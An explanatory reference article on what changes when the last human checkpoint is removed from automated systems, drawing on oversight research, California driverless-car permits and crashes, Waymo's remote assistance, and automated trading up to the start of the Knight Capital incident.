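# What changes when the last human checkpoint is removed from an automated pipeline

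## What a human checkpoint is, and why removing the last one might matter

A human checkpoint is a point in an automated process where a person has the information, time, authority and means to prevent or stop an outcome. Examples include a loan officer who can refuse an application and a safety driver who can take the wheel of a test car. As software improves, organisations remove these people from the process, usually a few at a time, to save time or money or to improve accuracy. Some organisations eventually reach the last human checkpoint, the final point where a person can step in before the outcome takes lasting effect. Some researchers see removing it as one more step in a decades-long process, while others think it allows the system to fail in ways that it could not before.

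For example, an email provider might use software to score every account and flag those that behave like spammers. The provider can then put a person in any of three places. With prior approval, a flagged account keeps working until an employee agrees to the ban. With supervision, the software bans accounts by itself while an employee watches the bans come through and can halt them. With later review, every ban takes effect, and a person looks at it only afterwards, when a customer appeals or an auditor samples last month's cases.

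Suppose a faulty update makes the software mistake wedding invitations for spam. Under prior approval, the employee sees the odd proposals in the morning, before anyone loses an account. Under supervision, a few hundred people lose their accounts before the employee notices and stops the bans. With later review alone, the software bans everyone who sends wedding invitations, and the first complaint comes from a customer who has already missed a flight confirmation. The reviewer can restore the account, but the customer has still lost the flight.

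### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe these arrangements by saying that a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but they use the phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes to distinguish the first two by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, without human input, but the person can prevent, change or override them. The paper compares the in-the-loop role to a gate and the on-the-loop role to a switch. As a rough test, the employee is in the loop if the bans wait while she is at lunch, and on it if they keep going out.

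A supervisor who watches a decision and rightly leaves it alone has no causal effect on it. Baum and Laux accept this, but add that her presence still matters because she would have stopped a bad decision. When there is nothing to correct, though, the records look the same whether she was alert or asleep.

Baum and Laux also sort the people on the loop by timing. Some watch in real time. Some review logs or weekly audits, so they can correct the system's future behaviour but not the decisions they are reviewing. Others set limits in advance on what the system may do and revise them as they see how it behaves. If a provider holds all bans overnight so that an employee can review the batch before any takes effect, Baum and Laux count this as real-time supervision with a delay, however many hours pass, because she can still stop each ban.

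They would still call the auditor "on the loop", since she can correct the process. A narrower usage is more helpful here, in which a human is out of the loop when nobody can stop or change an individual outcome before it takes lasting effect. Such a system may still have many people writing its rules beforehand and reading its logs afterwards.

Whether a machine has a human checkpoint can also depend on which of its decisions is meant. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for the first decision, on the loop for the second, and for the third can at most have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

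### What makes a checkpoint effective

Even with a person in the right place, each of the four requirements in the definition can fail separately. The employee who approves bans needs information, which means the messages themselves and not just a score of 0.93. She needs time to read them. She needs authority, so that her refusal stands even if her manager would like more bans. She also needs means, which here is a working button that takes effect before the harm does.

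*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists and legal scholars, divides the information requirement into three conditions. The relevant signs must be available to the overseer, she must notice them, and she must interpret them correctly. A warning buried on the fourth tab of a dashboard meets only the first condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper on interfaces for overseers, adds two conditions that concern the person more than the job: she must be in command of herself, which fatigue or drink can prevent, and she must want to do the work properly.

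Organisations often set up human checks that exist mainly on paper. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes how Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

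Review is nominal when the organisation records a person as reviewing but the person cannot, or does not, change outcomes. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "fictional human oversight". Review can be nominal even when the reviewer has the power to change outcomes. In Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff could reject a notice, but according to the EDPS, many passed notices through without proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices and not their accuracy.

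Even a conscientious reviewer with enough time may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested classification. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, even the experienced ones. Showing the computer's reasoning does not always help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations that came with simple, readable explanations made the choices worse. A person who accepts an answer because a computer gave it adds very little to the decision, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such decisions.

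An organisation cannot learn much from a high approval rate about whether it has a checkpoint or a nominal reviewer. As Kasneci and Kasneci point out, a reviewer who approves nearly everything may have an excellent system in front of her or may have stopped reading. They recommend deliberately adding errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer finds, as well as tracking how long she spends on each case and how often she overrides or escalates. The planted errors are the most informative of these measures because somebody knows the right answer in advance.

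### The case for a continuum

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were studying how people on the surface should share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer. Engineers in aviation and many other fields still use slightly different versions of the scale. The right-hand column of the table below applies the terms defined above.

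| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a range of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop (prior approval) |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop (supervision) |
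| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Later review |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Later review, if the person thinks to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Later review of whatever the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nowhere |

On such a scale, removing the last person is a move of one or two rows. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) adds further gradations. It splits the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and argues that designers can automate each to any degree from low to high. A spam filter might collect and analyse messages without help but leave half of the decisions to an employee. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, concludes that whether pilots and air traffic controllers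 stay in the loop is "not a binary choice" but a question of which level of automation to use.

People also remain involved at the top of the scale. In a text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan divides the supervision of a machine into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. An email provider that lets its software ban accounts unwatched has given up monitoring and intervening, but its staff still plan, program and learn. Gaube and colleagues include this kind of work in what they call systemic oversight, in which developers follow the system's results over days or weeks and redesign or retrain it.

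The stronger argument for the continuum is about the human overseers more than the scales. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded from research on human performance that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He sees the same problem in everyday products. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his comments to the Financial Times about Gmail's spam protection, where he said that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, and that people may not be good at judging which accounts to ban.

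If Green is right, many "last human checkpoints" stopped working long ago, even though people still staff them. A process with an exhausted approver is at level 5 on paper but near level 10 in practice, and removing the approver changes the paperwork more than the outcomes. Removal could even improve outcomes, because a company that knows no human will catch the system's errors has a better reason to test it. The EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing because they expect a human to catch any faults, and may use the human as an excuse to deploy a defective system.

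Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, called checking an automated system "an impossible task" for its operator. Designers automate a task because the computer does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the computer is doing it well. The operator cannot verify each step at the computer's speed, and can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions look acceptable.

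One weak point in this case is the scale itself. In a critique hosted by STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single line from manual to automatic assumes that more automation must mean less human control, when good design can often provide plenty of both. He also quotes Sheridan's rueful remark that the levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected". Numbering the ten levels does not show that they are evenly spaced. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, from approving an action to vetoing it, and that the numbering hides this. For the present question, the step from 6 to 7 is at least as important, because a person can still save the account at level 6 but at level 7 is only told afterward that it is gone.

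### The case for a break

Those who expect an abrupt change when the last human checkpoint is removed argue that the last reviewer is the only check that can stop a fault the designers did not foresee. They can make this argument while accepting nearly everything above about tired and biased reviewers.

An automatic stop is a rule, written in advance, that specifies a quantity to monitor, a threshold, and what should happen when the system crosses it. For example, the email provider might have its software halt all bans if it bans more than 1,000 accounts in an hour. This works against many faults, including ones whose cause nobody imagined, because a runaway process trips the limit regardless of its cause. But the designers did have to imagine the symptom. If the update makes the software ban the wrong 600 people an hour instead of the right 600, the count stays normal and the stop never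 triggers. An employee who opens three of the cases and finds three wedding invitations can recognize the mistake without a rule about weddings.

An automated system refers a difficult case to a person only if its designers built a way to do so. Without one, it may register high uncertainty and proceed anyway. The EDPS lists among the mistaken assumptions about automated decisions that a system will detect cases it can't handle and refer them to a person. Its example is a welfare system processing a claim with contradictory income records, or with hardship that no document proves.

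*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives perhaps the most careful version of the argument, for software that AI models write, defend and attack. Ghanem notes that each step towards full autonomy looks like a modest extension of the one before, and asks what is lost at the final step. He thinks machines can replace a good deal of human checking, and cites as evidence results such as those from the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, which forbade human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, and the judges accepted repairs for 68% of those found. The systems also found eighteen previously unknown flaws in real software. Different AI models, fixed rule-based analysers and mathematical proofs can all replace human checking for the kinds of fault they cover.

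He reserves a narrower role for people. They must answer for the result and have authority over the specification, the statement of what the system is supposed to do. Every automatic check compares the system with some specification, so a system that faithfully follows a wrong one passes them all. People must also be able to halt the process as a last resort, in case the internal checks have gone wrong too (they may share the system's blind spots). On this account, Bainbridge's operator is in a better position than she seems. She cannot follow the computer's steps, but she can ask whether the results are acceptable, which a check against a faulty specification doesn't test.

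The claim that the last person is the *only* such stop was probably safer when every automatic check was a number and a threshold. A second AI model, told to read a sample of bans and report anything peculiar, might well notice the weddings even without a rule about them. Somebody would still have to give it the power to halt the process, and it would have to differ enough from the model that issues the bans not to make the same mistake. Ghanem points out that a human reviewer also loses her independence if she sees the machine's verdict before forming her own view. So the argument for a break requires only that there be some faults that a person on the spot would see and the remaining machinery would miss.

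### A model of the two answers

A small piece of arithmetic shows where the two views part. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented.

When errors are unconnected, such as occasional wrongful bans, a reviewer who catches 30% of them lets 70% through. Removing her lets them all through, so the number that reach customers rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The factor is 1.11 for a reviewer who catches 10% and ten for one who catches 90%. The effect of removing a reviewer grows with the share of errors she catches, without any sudden jump, so the continuum view is right for errors of this kind.

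A continuing fault behaves differently, because it goes on doing harm until something stops it. What counts is the time to stop. Suppose that automatic stops act at a rate of *a* per hour and people at a rate of *b* per hour, so that a rate of 1 means an average wait of one hour if nothing else steps in. Suppose also that the two act independently and that their rates do not change. The chance that the automatic stops have not yet acted after *t* hours is then e^(−*at*), and for the people it is e^(−*bt*). The fault survives only if both have failed to act, which has the probability e^(−(*a*+*b*)*t*). Adding this up over all values of *t* gives the expected time to stop:

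expected time to stop = 1 / (*a* + *b*)

Removing the people sets *b* to zero.

| Automatic stops (*a*) | People (*b*) | Time to stop with people | Time to stop without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per hour | 1 per hour | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 per hour | 0.01 per hour | 0.99 hours | 1 hour |
| 0 | 1 per hour | 1 hour | No limit |
| 0 | 0.01 per hour | 100 hours | No limit |

Removing the people at most doubles the expected time to stop the fault in the first two rows, where the automation can detect it. In the last two rows, where it can't, the expected time rises from one hour or a hundred hours to infinity, because nothing remains that could stop the fault.

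A defender of the continuum will cite the bottom row, where the reviewer is so weak that a fault the automation cannot see runs for more than four days on average while a human is officially in charge. Most of the damage may be done by then, and the decline from a good reviewer to a bad one (from 1 hour to 100) happened while the human was still in place. These figures illustrate Green's argument, which is a strong one. The rate *b* can also fall on its own as people lose practice.

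"No limit" is also an exaggeration, because banned customers complain, and sooner or later a complaint reaches somebody who can act on it. If this later review catches faults at a rate of 0.001 per hour, an average wait of about six weeks, then a fault that the automation cannot detect lasts an average of 1,000 hours without a reviewer in the pipeline. It lasts about 1 hour with the good reviewer and about 91 with the weak one. Removing the reviewer therefore increases the fault's duration by a finite factor, about 1,000 for the good reviewer and 11 for the weak one. The size of the increase depends on how good the reviewer was and how quickly complaints get through.

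Such a jump can also go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose that the automation cannot detect one fault in a thousand, and that the automatic stops and the people each stop the faults they can detect at a rate of 1 per hour. With people present, the average time to stop over all faults is half an hour. Without them it is two hours, and half of that average comes from the one fault in a thousand. A company that ran a trial without reviewers and encountered a few dozen ordinary faults would measure a rise from half an hour to one hour, and might reasonably decide to accept it.

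## Driverless car permits: from safety driver to remote staff

California lets companies take the driver out of their cars in stages, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each stage. Under the current rules, which date from 28 April 2026, a company tests with a safety driver behind the wheel, then without one, and only then applies for deployment, which means running a service outside any testing programme (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver and six had permits to test without one, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's briefing for state legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

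In California, a light vehicle, rated at up to 10,000 pounds, must cover 50,000 miles with a safety driver before the company can test it without one, and another 50,000 miles driverless before deployment. Heavier vehicles, which the state previously barred, must cover 500,000 miles at each stage. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, the text of the testing rules, allows a truck company to drive up to 400,000 of the first 500,000 miles in other states. A low-speed shuttle needs only 10,000 miles. The 2018 rules did not require this progression.

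Fifty thousand miles of testing can expose a car that is plainly unready, but it is too little to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and police record about six million crashes, or roughly one per 500,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 61% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash, and a good safety driver would raise that chance by preventing some crashes.

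The company must also submit a safety case. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. One required topic is remote operations, for which the company must explain when a car requests help, what the staff can see, and how long the connection delays are. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech counts 14 such topics and notes that the rules never define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV considerable discretion. The company must describe its evidence but need not submit all of it because, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the full evidence may be highly technical and very long.

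### What the permit removes, and who is left

A safety driver must watch the road, the car's steering and braking, and how the software responds to both, and be ready to take over immediately. She must have held a licence for at least three years, and have no more than one violation point and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. A driverless permit lets the car operate without her, the only person who could intervene at driving speed.

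| Stage | Person in the driver's seat | Miles needed first (light / heavy) | Can the company charge passengers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Safety driver, ready to take over | None on public roads | No |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 / 500,000 with a safety driver | No |
| Driverless deployment | Nobody | A further 50,000 / 500,000 without a driver | Yes, subject to separate rules of the state's Public Utilities Commission |

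Safety drivers also produce evidence, because each takeover shows the company a situation that the car might have mishandled alone. Companies used to report every such "disengagement" during testing, but the California DMV dropped the requirement because the counts included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave it no meaningful safety insight. This was a reasonable objection, since a cautious company could easily look worse than a reckless one. Companies now report a takeover only if it was a response to a malfunction or degraded performance. Depending on how companies interpret those terms, the new reports could omit some of the most useful cases. For example, if the software runs as designed but misreads a scene, and the driver brakes, it isn't clear that anything has malfunctioned.

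Several people remain involved once the driver's seat is empty, most of them well before or after the moment when a driver would have acted. Managers decide which software the cars run. Peña (2026), chief safety officer of the robotaxi company Waymo, described its process in *Written Testimony* to the US Senate. The leads of twelve kinds of safety evaluation report to a steering committee, which makes a recommendation to a board of three executives. Waymo issues no software update without this review. This is a form of prior approval, but the executives approve a version of the software and never see the individual turns and stops it makes.

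The DMV's testing rules list seven changes to a company's service that need fresh approval from the agency, including a new area, a new type of road, and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. For a light vehicle, the company must drive another 25,000 miles under its permit for testing with a driver, so the safety driver returns temporarily. New driving software is not on the list, so Waymo's three executives may be the last people to approve an ordinary update.

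The DMV can also require a company to bring back safety drivers as a penalty, or restrict its fleet, area or hours. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

Firefighters and police have gained powers too. Since 1 July 2026, light-vehicle companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit have had to certify that they run an emergency telephone line, which someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. A voice link in the car must also reach remote staff within 30 seconds. If officials declare an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet out of it.

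An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer marks the behaviour as dangerous. The notice carries no specified penalty, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee finds it unclear how the DMV will respond. Although this review happens only after the violation, it could achieve more than a speeding ticket, which corrects one driver at most, because it may lead the company to fix a fault in every car it runs.

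None of these people can brake for a child who runs into the road, so once the safety driver is gone, that braking depends entirely on the software. If the software can't continue driving, it automatically brings the car to a stable stop, ideally out of traffic, which the rules call reaching a "minimal risk condition".

### How remote assistance works

The rules distinguish two kinds of remote staff. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car from elsewhere in real time. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal and leaves the driving to the software. A remote driver needs an individual permit and much the same record as a safety driver. An assistant needs training, certification for each type of request they handle, and a valid driving licence, which the California DMV has confirmed may be foreign. Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop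 in its lane. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* applies the same standards after deployment.

Suppose roadworks have half closed a lane and the software cannot determine which side of the cones to use. The car slows or stops and sends a request, with camera images, to an assistance centre. The centre assigns it to someone trained for that kind of problem, who checks the images and tells the car to pass on the left. The software compares her answer with what its sensors detect, and either follows it or rejects it. If the connection fails or the answer takes too long, the car typically pulls over and waits. If it can't pull over, someone has to go and retrieve it.

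The software must detect a problem before it sends a request to a remote assistant. If it misreads a scene with complete confidence, it sends no request and the assistant doesn't learn of the error. She can be an effective checkpoint for the requests she does receive, since the car has usually slowed down and she has some time to think.

The public learned some details about Waymo's remote staff in February 2026. In written testimony, Peña told senators that Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles "entirely without a human behind the wheel", and did not mention remote staff. At the hearing, he confirmed that Waymo uses them and that some work in the Philippines, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026). Waymo then gave Senator Edward Markey the figures he had been asking for. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time in Arizona,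 Michigan and two Philippine cities, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They advise the cars but do not drive them. Only a separate US team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car.

Waymo was then providing more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 new rides an hour. That is about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty, more than one person could watch.

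Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies the same questions, and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, presents their answers. Every company refused to disclose how often its cars need help. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, where the connection delay is 250 milliseconds in each direction, compared with 150 for those in the United States. Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

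The delays that the report emphasizes matter much less to an assistant advising a stopped car than they would to a remote driver, whose car would cover 22 feet at 30 mph during a half-second round trip. The report acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous for an assistant's work. The missing request rates are a more serious gap, because without them outsiders can't tell whether remote staff help only occasionally or are a routine part of the driving.

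The companies also told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found a case where Waymo's software did not. One of its cars sent a request for help, received incorrect information from a human remote assistant, and then passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. If nobody had answered, the car might well have stayed where it was.

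### Tempe, 2018: a driver who was not watching

The best-known failure of a safety driver occurred in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. It never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk.

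The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It did not brake hard then because Uber had programmed a one-second delay to prevent violent braking in response to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was in control. The company relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

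The driver could see the road and had the time, the authority and a brake pedal to stop the car, but she failed as a checkpoint because she wasn't paying attention. The NTSB blamed her distraction, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

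This is strong evidence for the view that human supervisors often stop contributing long before they are removed. In one respect, having a nominal supervisor was more dangerous than having none, since Uber could hardly have justified weakening the automatic brakes on a car with nobody in it. The driver's role was still useful in principle. Her failure did so much harm because she was the only protection against a fault that the software could not recognise, and a more alert person in the same seat would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

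California's rules for safety drivers require training in the limits of the system and in recovering from dangerous situations, but they don't require a camera, a second employee or anything else to check that the driver is watching.

### San Francisco, 2023: a car that moved after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The blow threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

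Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was programmed to respond to such a collision by getting out of traffic, so the car drove toward the side of the road at about 7 mph. The woman's lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software did not track them as part of a person.

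A driver would have seen a woman land in front of the car, felt the impact, and noticed that the woman had not reappeared, without needing to classify the collision. Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

It is much less likely that remote staff could have helped. A car that speeds up steadily to 7 mph and then slows steadily to a stop covers 20 feet in about four seconds. An assistant might have cut that distance roughly in half if she had already been watching the right camera, had reacted in a second and a half, and had a connection as fast as Waymo's domestic one. But assistants respond to requests and do not watch every car. By the time one had opened the request and understood the picture, the car would have stopped.

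The better remedy is to make the car wait. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay put after a crash of this kind. Remote staff can then check the camera images before the car moves, and their speed matters much less. Although they could not supervise the manoeuvre, they can approve it beforehand. However, a car that stops after a minor bump may block a lane and hold up an ambulance.

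In October 2021, a driverless test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to a diagnostic check that could treat a harmless rounding error as evidence that the car was in the wrong place. An alert safety driver might have taken the wheel in that time, but a remote operator would have had almost no chance to prevent the crash. When the DMV reinstated the company's permit in late 2022, it required a safety driver.

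In both cases, a safety measure failed. Cruise had designed its response for a car that should clear the road after a collision, and Pony.ai had designed its response for a car that had lost track of its position. Each made sense in the situation its designers had in mind, but the software applied it in a different one, with nobody in the car to notice.

The Cruise crash was also hard to review afterward. The DMV withdrew the company's permit after claims that Cruise had paused the video before it showed the dragging. With no driver to question, regulators depend heavily on what the company chooses to show them.

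### San Francisco, 2025: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software was supposed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, as human drivers are, and Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it had interpreted a signal correctly, and the power cut produced a surge of these requests, which left cars stopped in the road waiting for answers.

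Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Eventually the mayor called Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

A shared pool of assistants works well as long as cars need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars share 70 assistants, each car normally sends a request every two hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. (Only the 70 is a real figure.) About eight requests arrive each minute, so about eight assistants are busy and the cars hardly ever wait.

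Now suppose the traffic lights fail and every car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can handle at most 70 requests a minute. Once the queue has settled, 70 cars are receiving an answer and 350 are driving towards the next signal. The other 580 are standing in traffic, and each waits about eight minutes at every junction. To get rid of the queue, the company would need about 167 assistants, twenty times as many as are busy on an ordinary day.

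Such a queue would not have formed with a driver in each car, because 1,000 cars would have had 1,000 drivers. The weakness appeared while plenty of people were still on duty, so trouble can begin before the last person is removed. Sharing a few people among many cars removes most of the human capacity to help, but the loss isn't noticeable until the cars all need help at once.

The human checkpoint also helped cause the blockage. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its service and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It has since updated the software to handle dark signals better. Requiring a person's approval less often for this decision probably makes the streets safer, provided that the software reads dark junctions correctly.

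The April rules address how long dispatchers wait on the phone more directly than how long cars wait for help. A dispatcher should now reach someone within 30 seconds, but that person still has to get the car moving. Companies must explain to the DMV how they decide how many remote assistants they need, but an explanation based on ordinary days would have seemed adequate on 19 December. The rules on remote assistants set no minimum number per car.

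A driverless car can block a street even when there are enough remote assistants. In 2023, activists found that they could immobilise one by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, because there was no driver to get out and remove the cone.

### Crash rates and rare failures

Waymo's crash record is much better than these events might suggest. Peña compared its cars with human drivers over the same distance, in the same cities, on the same types of road and in similar conditions.

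| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | One tenth | 90% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | One twelfth | 92% |
| Airbag deployment | One fifth | 80% |
| Any injury | One fifth | 80% |

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the federal government and estimated the human crash rate from police records for the same areas. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

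The comparison above could partly reflect the age of the cars, since human drivers have older ones on average. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re addressed this by including recent cars with driver-assistance features among the human-driven ones. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Waymo had only two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers, so the exact size of that reduction is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

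Waymo carried out or took part in all of these studies. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so an attentive taxi driver would be a harder standard to beat. Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national average of about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had two or three deaths over the distance Waymo had covered by February 2026.

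The studies compare Waymo's cars with ordinary motorists, so they do not measure the effect of removing a safety driver. That would require comparing the same cars with and without one. Waymo's cars also had remote assistants throughout, so the results do not show how the software would perform alone.

Tesla provides less evidence. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car but not steer it. In January 2026 it began running a few cars there without this monitor, alongside others that still had one. Its California ride service still had employees in the driver's seat in early 2026. This gradual change could allow the comparison that Waymo's figures lack if Tesla assigned cars with and without a monitor to similar routes and published crashes and mileage separately for each group.

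Waymo's better average safety extends to at least some rare failures, since its cars have far fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do. The national figures are also fairly reassuring. From 2021 to mid-2026, automated-vehicle companies in the United States reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. A human driver might also have made some alarming crashes worse. SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) mentions a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica near the time of the hearing. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 before the impact, and estimated that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14.

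One kind of failure has got worse, and it barely shows up in crash rates. SFist also reports that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in Austin and six times in Atlanta, which doesn't add to a crash rate unless a car hits someone. A human driver who makes this mistake doesn't affect the city's other drivers, but when the software makes it, every car with that version may do the same, and the mistake continues until the company finds and fixes the fault.

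An average can completely hide failures that happen all at once. If 1,000 human drivers each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of blocking a road on any given day, about one of them does so each day, and a day with 100 blocked roads practically never comes. If 1,000 automated cars instead share a fault that stops all of them on one day in 1,000, the average is still one blocked road a day, but the city gets 999 quiet days and then one on which fire engines can't get through. A company could remove its drivers and see its crash rate fall for two years before such a day occurs.

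California's new monthly reports on immobilised cars should help, since companies must record how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same fleet stopped nearby at the same time. But the definition covers a car that someone has to retrieve or drive away, so it may exclude one that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's answer and then drives off by itself. Many of the stops in December 2025 may have been of this kind.

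## Automated trading: stopping a fault faster than people can

Financial firms stopped having people approve each trade long before there were driverless cars. A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one, so firms and exchanges rely on automatic stops. Staff watch the totals.

### How an order reaches the exchange

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares in one company. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so the fund's broker uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits the sale into small pieces and spreads them over the day. Brokers call the original instruction the parent order and the pieces child orders. One common algorithm, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), sells more when the market is busy, to get the fund roughly the day's average price. A router then picks an exchange for each child order, and the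 exchange's computer matches it with a buyer.

A person usually decides on the parent order or designs the strategy that generates it, but nobody approves the child orders. If there were 2,000 of them and a trader spent five seconds on each, she would need almost three hours, and most of the prices would be out of date by the time she approved them. She would also learn little from checking, because an order to sell 500 shares at the current price looks the same whether it is one of the 2,000 or a duplicate the program should not have sent.

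Brokers therefore put automatic checks, known as pre-trade controls, along the route. A hard block rejects any order above a limit, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block shows her a warning that she can dismiss.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault that lasted 45 minutes cost it more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the events in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

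The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code for the programme that it planned to install in its router, which ran on eight servers. The new code was to replace an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending more child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

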